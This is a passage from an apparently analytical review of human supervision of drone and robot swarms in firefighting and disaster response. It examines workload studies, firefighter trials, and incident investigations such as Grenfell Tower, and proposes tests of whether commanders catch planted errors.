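| 11 November, 13:00 | A | 0 | 80 | 0.9% |
| 11 November, 15:00 | A | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
| 12 November | B | 55 | 25 | 3.3% |
| 13 November | A | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 16 November | B | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 17 November, midday | B | 118 planned, 81 later | 30 to 125 | 6.1% |
| 18 November, morning | B | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
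| 18 November, afternoon | A and B together | 140 | 50 | None for A; B not measured |

These are the numbers of robots the team prepared, but fewer took part. On 16 November, the supervisor sent out 74 of the 91 physical robots in the first 35 minutes. The total passed 100 only after simulated robots joined. The next day the team prepared 118 physical robots, but network failures kept nearly all of them on the ground. The shift with 140 robots had two supervisors, who divided the town between them.

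The workload study therefore supports the claim that one person handled a mixed swarm of about a hundred robots, roughly three-quarters of them physical. This claim is narrower than the one in the study's title.

The Northrop Grumman team has a better claim to having used more than a hundred physical robots. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, report that one user controlled 174 of them, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. An earlier project under the same DARPA manager had needed two people for fifty aircraft. The Northrop Grumman supervisor gave orders with gestures that worked on a laptop, a touchscreen or a headset. The robots relayed messages to one another, while Raytheon's needed a clear line to a base station. The count of 174 does not show how much the user knew about the robots.

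### What caused overload

The table suggests that the number of robots contributed less to overload than other factors did. The highest share of overload came in a shift with only 26 simulated robots, held in a hotel conference room because of rain. Earlier that day, the same supervisor had 80 robots and was hardly ever overloaded. The shifts also differed in their missions and technical problems, so the table can't rule out that the number of robots matters.

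The longest overload of the exercise lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It began at 12:44 on 17 November, when the network had been failing for most of an hour and the team was switching to 30 simulated robots. The supervisor was trying to send orders while the system kept failing. Half an hour later, the same person had more than a hundred simulated robots at work, and their workload generally stayed within the normal range.

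On 16 November, the supervisor was most heavily loaded while trying to recover situational awareness. Workload peaked seven minutes into the mission, as the supervisor tried to find out which robots were still stuck over the launch area and whether those coming back had finished their tasks or were out of action. The longest overload that day lasted three minutes and 35 seconds and came as the supervisor tried to work out how many robots were still active and how many needed batteries.

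In the interview, Adams describes overloads of three to five minutes. That fits the longest ones, but others lasted two minutes or thirty seconds. Adams also cites the very windy day, 17 November, as an example. But the longest overload that day came during the network failure, about 45 minutes before the wind began bringing drones down.

Four minutes is a small part of a three-hour exercise, but in the night search about ten flags would arrive in that time, and one of them might show the man.

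The supervisors also linked high workload to particular tasks. Supervisor A felt "red lined" when the software chose robots unreliably and A had to pick them one at a time. In one shift, A had to select only simulated drones from a launch area that also contained real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. Both supervisors found that talking to colleagues added to their workload, because they had to shift their attention away from the virtual town and then find their place again.

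Taranta and colleagues describe command complexity, which is how a supervisor's effort grows as the number of robots rises. If each robot needs its own orders, twice as many robots take twice the effort. Effort grows faster still if the supervisor has to manage close coordination between robots. A play avoids this growth, but when the software couldn't be trusted to choose the robots, the supervisor had to go back to ordering them one by one. A fire service should therefore test a swarm with its automatic features switched off, because the supervisor has much more to do without them.

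Self-ratings missed some of the moments when workload was highest. At 10:43 on 16 November, as the longest overload of the day began, the supervisor's ratings put workload at 39 out of 100, below their average for the shift, while the sensors put it at 61. On 17 November, the researcher was distracted and missed the rating due at 12:40, the only one scheduled that day that would have coincided with a high estimate from the sensors.

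### Robots in one another's way

Some of the supervisor's work came from the robots obstructing one another. A robot's satellite position could be off by five metres, so each had to keep its distance from its neighbours. In what Brown and Adams call a blockage, a drone that couldn't find a clear route hovered and tried again, using up its battery.

The analysis covered the first hour of the visitors' day, when the plan sent out as many robots as possible at once. The records contain 241 blockages of up to a minute, 195 of them shorter than 30 seconds, and very few longer ones. Supervisors normally gave the robots time to clear blockages themselves. With visitors watching, this supervisor intervened early, moving some drones to a different height and giving others new tasks, which contributed to the overload in the first few minutes.

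Brown and Adams also ran 1,600 simulated missions in which 60 drones surveyed 12 buildings. They varied the spacing between drones on the ground and the number of takeoff waves, which were 90 seconds apart. Drones generally spent less time blocked when they started four or five metres apart rather than two. Two or three waves usually worked better than one, but with six, blockages sometimes increased again, perhaps because later waves met returning drones.

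Total time blocked was a better measure of congestion than the number of blockages. The worst jams often had fewer blockages, because drones stayed stuck over the launch area instead of moving on and getting blocked somewhere else. A supervisor watching a running count might therefore think that things were improving.

For the night search, thirty drones spaced four metres apart would fit in a car park of about 16 by 20 metres. Launching them in three waves of ten would delay the last wave by three minutes. Hunt and colleagues' experiment suggested that adding drones gradually may also make it easier to notice a lost one. But the best number of waves varied with the site and the plan, so a brigade would need to simulate or rehearse its own launch.

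The simulator seems good enough for this. When Brown and Adams ran the visitors' day plan through it, the simulated blockages came at similar times to the real ones (a correlation of 0.82), even though the simulation left out the supervisor's extra orders and the markers that put robots out of action.

### Workload is not control

Adams and colleagues report that the supervisors completed their missions, often in difficult conditions. They measured workload, stress and fatigue, but not what the supervisors knew about the swarm or how often they noticed a mistake. DARPA had placed the markers, so researchers could in principle have compared what a supervisor believed about a building with what was there, which would have been much closer to a test of control.

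On 17 November, a day with gusts of 28 miles an hour, the supervisor launched the plan at 13:31 with 81 physical robots prepared. Some of the older drones began falling out of the sky almost at once. The display had stopped receiving the robots' positions, and for several minutes, until the positions came back, the supervisor could not send new orders. After changing a communications setting, the supervisor began recalling the older drones at 13:37. At 13:40 the workload estimate was 55, which counts as normal.

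Supervisor A described a similar problem when the network slowed and positions on the display were at least half a minute old: "We were flying blind." The team kept giving orders anyway.

Even when the network worked, the supervisor had little power to change the plan. Supervisor A said there was no real way to amend it in response to new information, and that releasing the wrong phase could have serious consequences. The supervisors adapted by stopping tasks and issuing new plays. If the incident commander in the night search moved the search to the quarry face, the supervisor would also have to stop tasks and issue new plays. Preparing plays was one of the things that raised workload, so the change would make the supervisor's job harder just when the commander needed a quick response.

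When two supervisors shared the swarm on 18 November, supervisor B sometimes had to work out whether something near the boundary between their halves of the town resulted from B's own orders or A's. The log didn't record which supervisor gave each order, so it couldn't be used to check afterwards. A brigade with two supervisors would need to record this so that an inquiry could establish who sent each drone where.

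### From a mock town to a wildfire

Adams thinks the results will carry over to wildfires, disasters and deliveries. In the interview with Oregon State University, Adams argues that one person can supervise many robots if the robots deal with most problems themselves and the display shows only what the person needs. Adams sees the military exercises as a demanding test of this, with bad weather, tall buildings and poorer communications than a civilian operator would normally have. Adams suggests that drones could light controlled fires along a ridge at night, which firefighters now do on foot in rugged country, or survey damaged trees afterwards, but calls the results a first step towards such systems.

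The case for applying these exercises to emergency response is strongest for the routine work of supervision, because assigning tasks, choosing free robots and planning routes are much the same in a mock town and a burning forest. If software can do these jobs reliably, a fire service doesn't need a pilot's full attention on every drone.

The findings about supervisors apply less well to emergency response. Both supervisors in the study had helped to develop the system, had worked on the project since 2017 and used the display for three to eight hours a week. When failures occurred on 17 November, supervisor B repaired the display during the mission. A fire officer who used the swarm a few times a year could not be expected to do that, or to guess, as supervisor A did, how the route planner might misinterpret an order. The study also had only two supervisors, too few to show how much people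 vary.

The exercises also removed most of the problem of false alarms, because a printed marker is easy for a camera to recognise and the software looked up its meaning in a table. There is no such table for deciding whether a pale blur in a thermal image of a wood is a man or a sheep. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition, or having to show how confident the software is, might increase the workload. They expect even a few live video feeds to do the same, and the supervisor in the night search has to deal with both unreliable recognition and live video.

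Communications may be worse in an emergency, too. Adams makes the comparison with commercial drones, which are likely to have good mobile coverage. A quarry or a smoke-filled valley may have none, and the night search area is sixty times the size of the mock town. The robots also flew in military airspace, without the outside air traffic that troubled pilots in Oregon State's simulated wildfire.

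*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), a later study with the delivery company Wing, partly filled the gap on awareness by asking participants questions about the situation as they worked. It also estimated their workload, which never approached the overload threshold and fell during the uneventful tasks, by almost ten points in one condition. A low and falling workload is comfortable for a delivery service, but in a search it might mean that attention is fading.

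A fire service could build a tougher test from the same methods. An officer who had not worked on the software could command thirty drones searching an unfamiliar wood, with volunteers lying under some of the trees. Halfway through, the organisers could freeze one drone's camera, delay the positions on the map by half a minute and have the incident commander redirect the search to a new area. They could record how long the officer took to notice each fault and whether the drones reached the new area in time to be useful.

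## Trials and interviews with fire and rescue services

The two supervisors at Fort Campbell had spent four years helping develop their swarm. Firefighters who take part in research usually spend only a few hours with a swarm, which is often imaginary or simulated. But they know things that developers may not, such as who talks to whom at a fire and what a commander has time to look at. Some have helped design these systems, and others have tried them in exercises.

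### Planning a swarm on a paper map

For *Drone Swarms in Forest Firefighting* (2020), Bjurling, Granlund and colleagues held two workshops with three unit commanders and five firefighters trained to fly drones, all from two Swedish fire departments that already used drones. Participants moved small plastic cubes around a printed map, rather than flying drones, to show how they would fight a forest fire with one drone and then the same fire with a swarm.

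With one drone, the operator finds the edges of the fire, access roads and water, and works out with the area commander how the fire might spread. The commander then makes the plan. While the crews work, the operator stays close to the commander and often keeps the drone on the ground, sending it up every 10 to 15 minutes to check how the fire has changed. The commander can therefore put questions directly to someone who has watched the video.

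Participants imagined a swarm doing many jobs at once. In dry weather, a line of drones several kilometres long would sweep a high-risk area. If one detected a possible fire, it would call others to check while the rest closed the gap. Once crews arrived, the swarm would watch the main fire, look for new ones, light the ground at night and help keep firefighters from being surrounded.

Bjurling and colleagues used these plans to identify four levels at which an operator would deal with a swarm: the whole swarm, a group within it, a single drone, and the equipment a drone carries. In the night search, the supervisor might redraw the search boundary, send five drones to the quarry, steer drone 17 closer to a warm shape and switch on its spotlight. Most swarm experiments test only the first two levels and may underestimate the supervisor's workload, because a supervisor steering one drone still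 has to keep track of the others.

The study provides little information about incident command, even though three commanders took part. Bjurling and colleagues included the unit commander's interactions with the operator in their diagram but treated them as peripheral. They also note that when people are asked about technology that doesn't exist yet, they leave out details and become too sure of its effects. Participants did expect false detections, since they wanted other drones to check each possible fire, but the workshops could not show what participants would do if those drones made the same mistake.

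### What firefighters in South Bend wanted to know

*The Next Generation of Human-Drone Partnerships* (Agrawal, Abraham and colleagues, 2020) describes how 15 emergency responders from South Bend, Indiana, helped ten researchers design DroneResponse, a system that lets several drones search a river for someone in the water. The responders included the fire chief, the city's drone coordinator and six other certified pilots. They worked with simulated drones, and an early version had three drones. The chief helped to judge the screens, but nobody used them to command an incident.

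The researchers first used illustrated cards to teach the firefighters about design faults that harm situational awareness. One card showed a low-battery warning that could have belonged to either of two drones. They then ran through scenarios on the prototype, asking the firefighters what was happening and what they wanted to be able to do. Among other things, the firefighters wanted to know:

- how the software tells a person clinging to a branch from a rescuer standing on the bank
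- whether a detector trained on ordinary pictures would work with infrared
- why a drone was flying where it was
- where "home" was, when a drone with a low battery was returning to it.

The question about infrared came from pilots who had thought about how a detector learns. The supervisor in the night search needed to ask the same kind of question about trees. A brigade that buys a finished system may never hear anyone raise such questions.

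The firefighters also wanted a separate colour for alarms about possible victims. Once they confirmed a sighting, they wanted the system to send the victim's position straight to the rescue boat, which would save a radio call.

The researchers distinguished the incident commander from a drone commander, who would direct the drones. They added a third role, a technical operator who would only look after the drones, after the firefighters insisted on giving a possible victim their full attention. A fire service that buys a swarm to save staff may need two people to run it, in addition to anyone checking flags.

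The South Bend design later became part of a more formal model. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, by Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, describes a rescue in which a drone detects someone and starts to follow them. The drone commander looks at the pictures and confirms the sighting, and the incident commander confirms it again and sends the boat. Elsewhere in the paper, the drone asks the incident commander for confirmation directly. The difference matters because an incident commander who gets only a message, without the pictures, has little basis for disagreeing with the drone and can confirm little more than that the drone commander sounded sure.

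The model also lets people change how much a drone may do alone. If the weather differs from the conditions its detector was trained on, they can stop it from following anyone without permission. They can also give the drones information, such as where fallen trees tend to trap victims. Both features would help a swarm respond to the commander's reasons, but the paper presents a design and does not test them with responders.

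### A drone that flew off the screen

The South Bend scenarios included deliberate faults. In one, a drone with more than 80% of its battery left returned home for a new battery. In another, the red drone malfunctioned, but the controller marked red was paired with the blue drone. Agrawal and colleagues used these faults to prompt suggestions, such as permanently coloured controllers. They did not count how many people noticed each fault.

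When a simulated drone flew off the edge of the map, the firefighters recognised that it had flown away but then stopped monitoring it, although its status was still on the screen. One firefighter admitted, "we did not know what was happening".

The researchers responded by adding alarms and making the technical operator responsible for runaway drones. That may work for a single drone, but every new alarm competes for attention with alerts about people. Agrawal and colleagues accept that a quiet design session is a poor place to study how people lose track of what automation is doing, so they left this for outdoor tests with real drones, noisy fire engines and people in the water.

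### Two drones at a volunteer exercise

Outdoor exercises add noise and crowds to a trial. For *Firefighters’ Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (2024), Li, Katsiuba and colleagues took two drones to the exercises of two volunteer fire departments in Switzerland in autumn 2022. One exercise simulated a building fire with a smoke machine, and the other used a real fire in a forest. Together they involved 67 firefighters, 22 bystanders and six people playing victims. A large drone with a spotlight and loudspeaker watched from above while a small one searched for victims.

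A general commander led each exercise with a new assistant called a drone officer, who watched the video and messages on a tablet and told the commander what mattered. The participants believed the drones were autonomous, but hidden pilots were flying them. The researchers measured people's impressions through 50 interviews, 25 with firefighters and their officers and only one with a general commander.

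The drones took off within a minute of the alarm, while the volunteers needed another 15 to 20 minutes to arrive. In the meantime, the commander could see the scene and start assigning tasks. Several firefighters said the drones helped them find victims faster.

They particularly liked the spotlight. It showed crews exactly where a victim was and stayed there until they arrived, so nobody had to remember the position. Loudspeaker messages helped to move bystanders away but could be ambiguous. One bystander described a drone telling people to walk along a fence when two groups were standing beside it.

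According to the paper's abstract, both the audio and the interface contributed to information overload. The interviews support this only partly. Most complaints about the audio came from bystanders, who could not always tell whom the drone was addressing. The clearest report of overload came from the drone officer in the first exercise, who had trouble picking out crucial messages on the tablet under pressure. The researchers added a list that ordered messages by time and highlighted the essential ones, and firefighters at the second exercise liked the pop-up that announced a victim. Only two people used the tablet, so this is weak evidence that the list solved the problem.

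In *Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones* (2025), Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues report that several firefighters in field trials found drone lights easy to understand but said that audio messages added to overload. The paper argues for a set of design ideas and doesn't give the number of participants, so it's unclear how common the complaint was.

### Why firefighters want a person in between

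Firefighters in Thailand told Boonyard and colleagues that they preferred getting updates from a drone pilot to getting them from the drone. One coordinator said that automatic alerts were sometimes ambiguous, so the team asked the pilot to clarify them before acting.

This works well when the pilot knows more than the alert contains. Someone flying one drone has been watching its video and may remember that the warm shape moved, but someone supervising thirty may know only that a flag appeared with a score of 0.62. The commander might still trust the report more because a calm human voice delivered it, even though the supervisor had added nothing. To keep the benefit that the Thai firefighters described, the supervisor has to look at the evidence before speaking.

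The Swiss firefighters had similar reservations. Many wanted drones to suggest options and leave the decision to people. Higher-ranking officers tended to be more open to machine decisions, because a machine can weigh many factors quickly. One firefighter worried that crews would come to rely on the drones and say, "the drone went looking and it didn't find anything. It's fine." A commander who relied on the green squares over the wood would be making this mistake. The exercise did not test whether crews would do this.

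The commander of the building exercise suggested another way to reduce overload: sending thermal pictures and sensor readings directly to firefighters' helmets. The commander would then have fewer messages to pass on. However, a crew might change its route because of a picture the commander had never seen, so the crew would need to report the change.

The same commander said he would never take a drone on a real mission without practising with it about ten times. That would be sensible if the practice included the system's typical failures. But skilled human pilots flew the drones in the Swiss exercises, so any mistakes were the pilots' and not the software's. Ten such exercises might make a commander confident in software that nobody had yet tried.

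### Late and missing aircraft on NASA's map

*Integration and Testing of a UAS Airspace Management System* (Bakowski, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes NASA's first field evaluation of tools for flying drones at wildfires when smoke or darkness grounds crewed aircraft. The evaluation took place in the hills near Salinas, California, in spring 2025, with a simulated fire. Each of the 11 runs used three real drones and lasted an hour and a quarter on average. Each drone had its own crew, so the test did not involve a swarm.

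Each crew had a portable case with a computer and a radio. A participant used a map to mark out the block of airspace that the crew's drone would use, with height limits and times. The software rejected any block that overlapped another or extended beyond the airspace reserved for the fire, and it gave a warning if a drone left its block. One drone carried a radio relay, which let the cases share data across the hills.

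The participants had experience flying drones at wildfires, and members of the drone crews stood in when no such person was available. Seven or eight people answered each set of questions. An expert played an "approver", who checked each block and gave permission by radio, but nobody acted as incident commander.

All eight people who rated the display's usability called it high or very high. Everyone agreed at least somewhat that the display supported their awareness of five things, including the position of nearby crewed aircraft.

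During some runs, updates about other drones arrived late and some crewed aircraft did not appear on every map, so a few participants gave lower marks for consistency and timeliness. One wrote that bad aircraft data "creates uncertainty/affects decision making". Another pointed out the danger of learning too late that a drone had left its block.

These results don't strictly conflict, because the faults affected only some runs and the first question was about how helpful the display was. Still, people can report an aircraft missing from the display only if they notice it another way, such as by hearing its engine, so the questionnaires cannot measure how many went unnoticed. In NASA's laboratory test of an automated assistant, pilots rated their awareness as highly when they mostly missed a failing battery as when they caught it.

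NASA planted errors by having participants submit 19 blocks that overlapped another crew's and 20 that broke the limits of the reserved airspace, and the software detected them. This was a useful test of the software, but it doesn't show whether people would notice a conflict, because NASA staff had guided the participants in creating each one.

In another exercise, crews submitted their plans before the relay drone had taken off. Each case then had information only about its own crew's drone, so participants had to describe their airspace to the approver over the radio. The same could happen in the quarry if the rock face blocked the signal. The command vehicle's map would need to show that it had lost contact with the drones, because an area with no flags could otherwise be mistaken for one with nobody in it.

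### Overriding a machine's plan

Some systems recommend where to send people as well as producing maps. *A Disaster Response System based on Human-Agent Collectives* (Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues, 2016) describes software for use after events such as earthquakes. A human-agent collective is a team of people and software that can pass control between them. The system turns reports from the public into a map of likely emergencies, helps a few operators send drones to check them, and then assigns tasks to responders on the ground. The researchers designed it with the disaster charity Rescue Global, Hampshire Fire and Rescue, and other organisations.

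The task planner was tested in a game on a university campus. In each of four half-hour sessions, eight players walked between 20 virtual targets while two researchers from the university ran the headquarters. Most of the 40 participants were students. No drones flew, and no incident commander took part.

In the first version, the planner sent its instructions straight to the players on foot. In the second, headquarters could approve or change them first.

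| | Planner instructs players directly | Headquarters checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments counted | 51 | 39 |
| Accepted by the players on foot | 24 (47%) | 30 (77%) |
| Completed | 21 (41%) | 28 (72%) |

In the second version, headquarters was willing to disagree with the planner. It approved 39 of the planner's 45 assignments and created five of its own. After tasks had started, its messages to players led to five cancellations and five more overrides.

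Checking by headquarters may not be the main reason for the improvement. The second version also had a better map for the players, a message that discouraged them from refusing tasks, and a new planning method that allowed for refusals. In pilot sessions, changing only the planning method cut refusals from eight to none. The significance tests treat each assignment as independent, although the same few people received several each. The success rate also leaves out the six plans that headquarters did not approve. Counting them as failures lowers it from 72% to 62%, still well above 41%.

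The larger problem for judging control is that nobody recorded which plans were bad. The six that headquarters held back may have been mistakes, or they may have been better than what replaced them. Some of the 39 that it approved may have been poor. A count of overrides shows that people could and sometimes did change the plan, but not whether they changed the right ones.

An earlier trial better shows why people need to be able to object. Players sometimes ignored the planner because it had no information about how tired they were or which team-mates they preferred to work with. A system under meaningful control should respond to human reasons such as tiredness. In the night search, a planner without this information might send the nearest team to the quarry even though its members had been walking for three hours.

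The drone flight planner worked in a similar way. If an operator gave one drone a task, the planner divided the remaining tasks among the others. In laboratory studies, people did better with this help than when they assigned every drone themselves, especially after some drones had dropped out. But Ramchurn and colleagues found that some operators relied on the planner too much, even though they could override it.

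The system also recorded provenance and used it to correct orders. If an operator marks a target as a damaged building and later realises that it is a source of water, the software finds every plan based on the mistake and notifies the commander who approved it. In tests, the notice arrived in less than a minute. If a second look at 22:46 showed that the blur by the quarry was a rock, the commander could stop the eight people on their way there. The correction still depends on someone discovering the error.

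Disaster specialists who later watched researchers demonstrate the whole system were mostly enthusiastic, but they pointed out that a real earthquake response takes days and that organisations must first agree on what to share. They also wanted the map of likely emergencies on the same screen as the drones. Their comments are helpful for the design, but they do not show how the specialists would have used the system themselves.

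### Demonstrations by industry

*Fire Swarm 2* (Magill, 2025), which relies mainly on the organisers' account, describes Operation Fire Swarm 2, a trial held at an airport in Fort Worth, Texas, in August 2025. A group of drones searched for simulated fires and sent the locations to aircraft that pretended to drop water. One of these aircraft was a crewed helicopter. The organisers had planned to use two helicopters, but one broke down and they replaced it with a simulated one. The aircraft flew about five missions in two and a half days.

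The organisers called it the first fully autonomous operation of its kind with live flights. It showed that software from several companies could plan routes and keep the aircraft apart. In the scenario, an incident commander planned the response, but the listed team included no fire service, only companies, an airport operator and a university. Magill reports no results on workload, situational awareness or the number of errors people caught.

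The search drones sent updated fire locations directly to the aircraft dropping water. This is faster than passing the locations through a command post, but it removes a point at which a person might question them. The organisers could have tested human control by sending one wrong location and recording whether anybody stopped the drop.

Fire services are now training with drones that carry foam, which raise the same questions about supervision. *Testing the new generation of AI-enabled fire-extinguishing drones* (Zander, 2026) reports that crews in Aspen, Colorado, are learning to fly them, though it is still uncertain how effective the drones are. San Bernardino County in California plans to use five from 2027 (Ryan, 2026, *California Fire Department Orders Autonomous Firefighting Drones*). One operator can control all five, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *California county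 deploys autonomous firefighting drones with 500-gallon foam payload*. That is the number the controls allow, which may be more than the operator can keep track of at a busy fire.

*Drones Are Already on the Front Lines of Wildfire Response* (Hossain, 2026) reports that US federal agencies already use drones to map fires and find hotspots, while researchers are still testing ground robots and AI forecasts of fire and smoke.

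### Testing whether commanders catch errors

Interviews and workshops are good for finding needs and fears that a developer might miss. Trials reveal practical problems, such as an ambiguous loudspeaker message or a map that updates late. Researchers can test whether a commander would catch a swarm's mistake only if they know there was one, and the surest way to know is to introduce the mistake deliberately.

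| Study | What flew | Part played by commanders | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bjurling and colleagues | Nothing | Three planned on a paper map | None |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Nothing; simulated drones | The fire chief helped with the design | Faults in drones and controllers |
| Li and colleagues | Two drones with hidden pilots | One led each exercise | None |
| Bakowski and colleagues | Three drones per run | None | Airspace conflicts that participants knew about |
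| Ramchurn and colleagues | Nothing in the campus game | Researchers played headquarters | None |

Only the two Swiss commanders led a response with real drones, and their trial did not test whether they would find a planted error. The Danish alert studies came closer to such a test because the researchers had decided which alerts needed inspection, but the participants did the supervisor's job, not the commander's.

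A fair test also needs correct reports. Suppose three of twelve reports are wrong. A commander who rejects them all catches every error but also discards nine real sightings, while one who accepts them all keeps those sightings but misses the three errors. Organisers would have to score both kinds of mistake and take delay into account, because a commander might get every answer right by waiting for another drone each time.

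Small trials can't rule out occasional failures. If n commanders each face one planted error and all of them catch it, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With ten commanders, this is 26%, and with twenty it is 14%. Getting below 5% would take about sixty commanders. Planting several errors for each commander would help, but less than adding more commanders, because someone who has found one planted error will start looking for the next.

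The error also has to reach the person being tested. If the organisers plant a false flag and the supervisor dismisses it, they have tested only the supervisor. To test the commander, they could ask the supervisor to read out a scripted message, such as "Casualty confirmed, quarry, east side", while the thermal clip in the command vehicle shows a sharp-edged rock. They could then record whether the commander opens the clip, asks who confirmed the sighting, or sends the team at once. Any team sent would walk to a safe spot well back from the quarry edge.

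Before scoring anyone, the organisers should check that the commander could have found the error. If the radio message and the shared map come from the same false report, and only the supervisor can see the clip, even an alert commander has nothing to compare them with. A failure would then be evidence against the arrangement, and more training for commanders would not fix the problem.

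## Real emergencies, systems in service and the rules on supervision

The organisers of an exercise know which reports are false because they planted them. After a real emergency, investigators have to work out what commanders knew, what they could have known and whether it would have mattered. One of the most thorough attempts concerns the June 2017 fire that killed 72 people at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London. Police helicopters filmed the fire, but for hours the fire commanders on the ground could not see the footage.

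### The helicopter over Grenfell Tower

The first-phase report of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2019), chaired by Sir Martin Moore-Bick, covers the night of the fire. At first the fire brigade told residents to stay in their flats. This "stay put" advice relies on walls, floors and doors keeping a fire inside the flat where it starts, which is called compartmentation. At Grenfell, the fire climbed the cladding on the outside and spread into other flats.

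| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 00:54 | First report of the fire |
| 01:00 | First firefighters arrive |
| 01:26 | Police declare a major incident as flames reach the roof |
| Just before 01:50 | First police helicopter arrives; 168 of the 297 people inside have escaped |
| 02:23 | Helicopter footage shows flames moving from the east face to the south face |
| 02:35 to 02:47 | The control room, then the commander at the scene, abandon the "stay put" advice |
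| After 10:00 | The fire brigade first receives helicopter footage |

Thompson (2019) explains in *NPAS helicopter encryption error 'contributed' to Grenfell deaths* that police helicopters encrypt their video, so a fire service command unit needs the same key to watch it. On the night of the Grenfell Tower fire, several of the regular helicopters were being serviced. Those that came defaulted to a channel for police users instead of the one for all the emergency services, and London Fire Brigade didn't have the key to that channel. The crews hadn't been trained on the difference and didn't realise that the brigade couldn't see their pictures.

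A fire service witness told the inquiry that he had repeatedly asked for the helicopter video, according to the trade magazine Inside Housing. He believed that the police had scrambled the signal without telling the brigade. The helicopter crews thought they were sharing their video, and the people asking for it did not know why they never received it.

The police channel was a default setting, like the 70% detection rate in the night search. Nobody chose it for this fire, and the people who depended on it could not discover the problem from where they were.

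The services also failed to share information that needed no encryption key and could have been passed on in one phone call. Local Government Lawyer's *Confusion over roles of council and tenant management organisation* reports that the fire brigade declared a major incident at least half an hour after the police did, and that neither told the other.

### What the pictures might have changed

The inquiry thought that an aerial view of all four sides of the building would have been "extremely valuable". Commanders seem to have believed that the fire was only on the outside. Aerial pictures might have shown them that it had entered many flats and that compartmentation had failed, and might have led the brigade to declare a major incident sooner.

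Thompson's headline goes further than this. In the passage he quotes, "contributed" describes the commanders' failure to realise that the fire was inside, which delayed the change in advice to residents. The inquiry didn't find that the encryption error had caused particular deaths. The pictures could have saved someone only if a commander had seen and understood them, changed the advice earlier and got it to that person while they could still escape.

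The timing limits how much the pictures could have helped. According to the inquiry, commanders could and should have decided to evacuate between 01:30 and 01:50. They already had enough evidence to decide without the pictures. The helicopter arrived at the end of that period, so its pictures might have shortened the delay by up to an hour. An hour mattered a great deal, because 129 people were inside when the helicopter arrived.

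Even if commanders had seen flames in the windows, they would still have needed to understand that "stay put" no longer protected anyone. The inquiry found that the brigade had not trained its commanders to recognise when a building like this needed evacuating. In terms of Klein's model, they lacked the prototype they needed to interpret the cue. Better pictures might have made up for some of this lack of training, because fire visible in flat after flat is harder to misread than a report from one stairwell, but the inquiry could not test that.

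The pictures never arrived at Grenfell, so the fire isn't evidence that aerial video overloads commanders. Shared keys and a check before take-off would fix the delivery failure, but overload requires fewer reports or more people to deal with them. Fixing delivery could also expose an overload problem, because crews at Grenfell were already recording information on whiteboards and on the walls of the tower, and somebody would have had to stop what they were doing to watch the video.

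When the first drone takes off, a brigade's supervisor could check in a few seconds that the picture is arriving by asking someone in the command vehicle to read back the clock on it. A green light marked "transmitting" would not be enough, since the police helicopters were transmitting too.

### When the data did arrive

In other disasters, people had the sensor data and still misread the situation. In one of the most relevant cases, US helicopters fired on three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, in February 2010 and killed as many as 23 civilians. A drone crew in Nevada had watched the convoy for more than three hours and described it to the ground commander, who was expecting an attack.

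The US military's investigation, led by Major General Timothy McHale, found that the commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. It also found that the drone crew had ignored or played down signs that the people were not a threat. Analysts in Florida, watching the same video, had reported possible children, but the description changed to adolescents as the report passed along the chain.

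Military officials later named information overload as an underlying cause, because the crew was handling dozens of radio and text exchanges while watching the video. Overload is a plausible cause, but alone it would produce errors in both directions. The crew's errors mostly made the convoy look more dangerous, which suggests they were also seeing what they expected to see.

A fire service could make the same mistake with the radio message in the night search, where "possible casualty" can become "casualty" just as "children" became "adolescents". In this case the mistake happened with a single drone and several people watching, so limiting the number of machines won't prevent it.

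The other investigation concerns an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept changing how it classified her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. The operator in the driver's seat was looking at her phone.

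The board found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. Some months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company. She failed at her job, but she also fits the description of a moral crumple zone.

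Cases like these can show that something is possible and how it happened. Grenfell shows that a commander may not see the fire even with a camera overhead. But three cases, none of which involved a swarm, can't show how often video goes missing or a crew misreads it. Investigators study disasters, and hardly anyone investigates the incidents where the video helped, or where a commander ignored it and was lucky. Each disaster also had several causes, so it's hard to say what would have happened if one of them had been different.

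### Drones at fires in late 2026

The established uses of drones at American wildfires are simpler than most of the systems in the laboratory studies. US federal agencies use them to map fires, find hotspots and start planned burns, as Hossain reports. In August 2026, for example, specialists flew a drone to look for hotspots at the Timber Fire near Big Sur, California.

These jobs don't require a swarm. A crew can fly one drone along the edge of a fire and tell the commander what they see, much as the Swedish firefighters did in their workshop. Starting burns carries a different risk from mapping, because a mistake can start a fire in the wrong place rather than put an error on the map.

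News about more autonomous groups of drones often does not distinguish between buying them and using them. A Tom's Hardware headline said that a California county "deploys" firefighting drones, but the county, San Bernardino, does not plan to use its five drones until 2027.

| System | Stage in late 2026 | What it shows about supervision |
|---|---|---|
| US federal wildfire drones | In use at fires | Crews can fit drones into wildfire work; this says little about swarms |
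| San Bernardino's five foam drones | Ordered, for use from 2027 | A fire service will buy a system that lets one operator control five aircraft |
| Aspen's foam drones | Crews in training | Crews need practice before use; the drones' effectiveness is uncertain |
| Operation Fire Swarm 2 | Trial with simulated fires | Software from several companies can coordinate aircraft |

San Bernardino's order has one operator for five aircraft. That is far fewer than the hundred or more robots each supervisor handled in the US military exercises, but those supervisors had helped to build their system and had several colleagues supporting them. A fire service that counts only the operator may underestimate how many people it needs.

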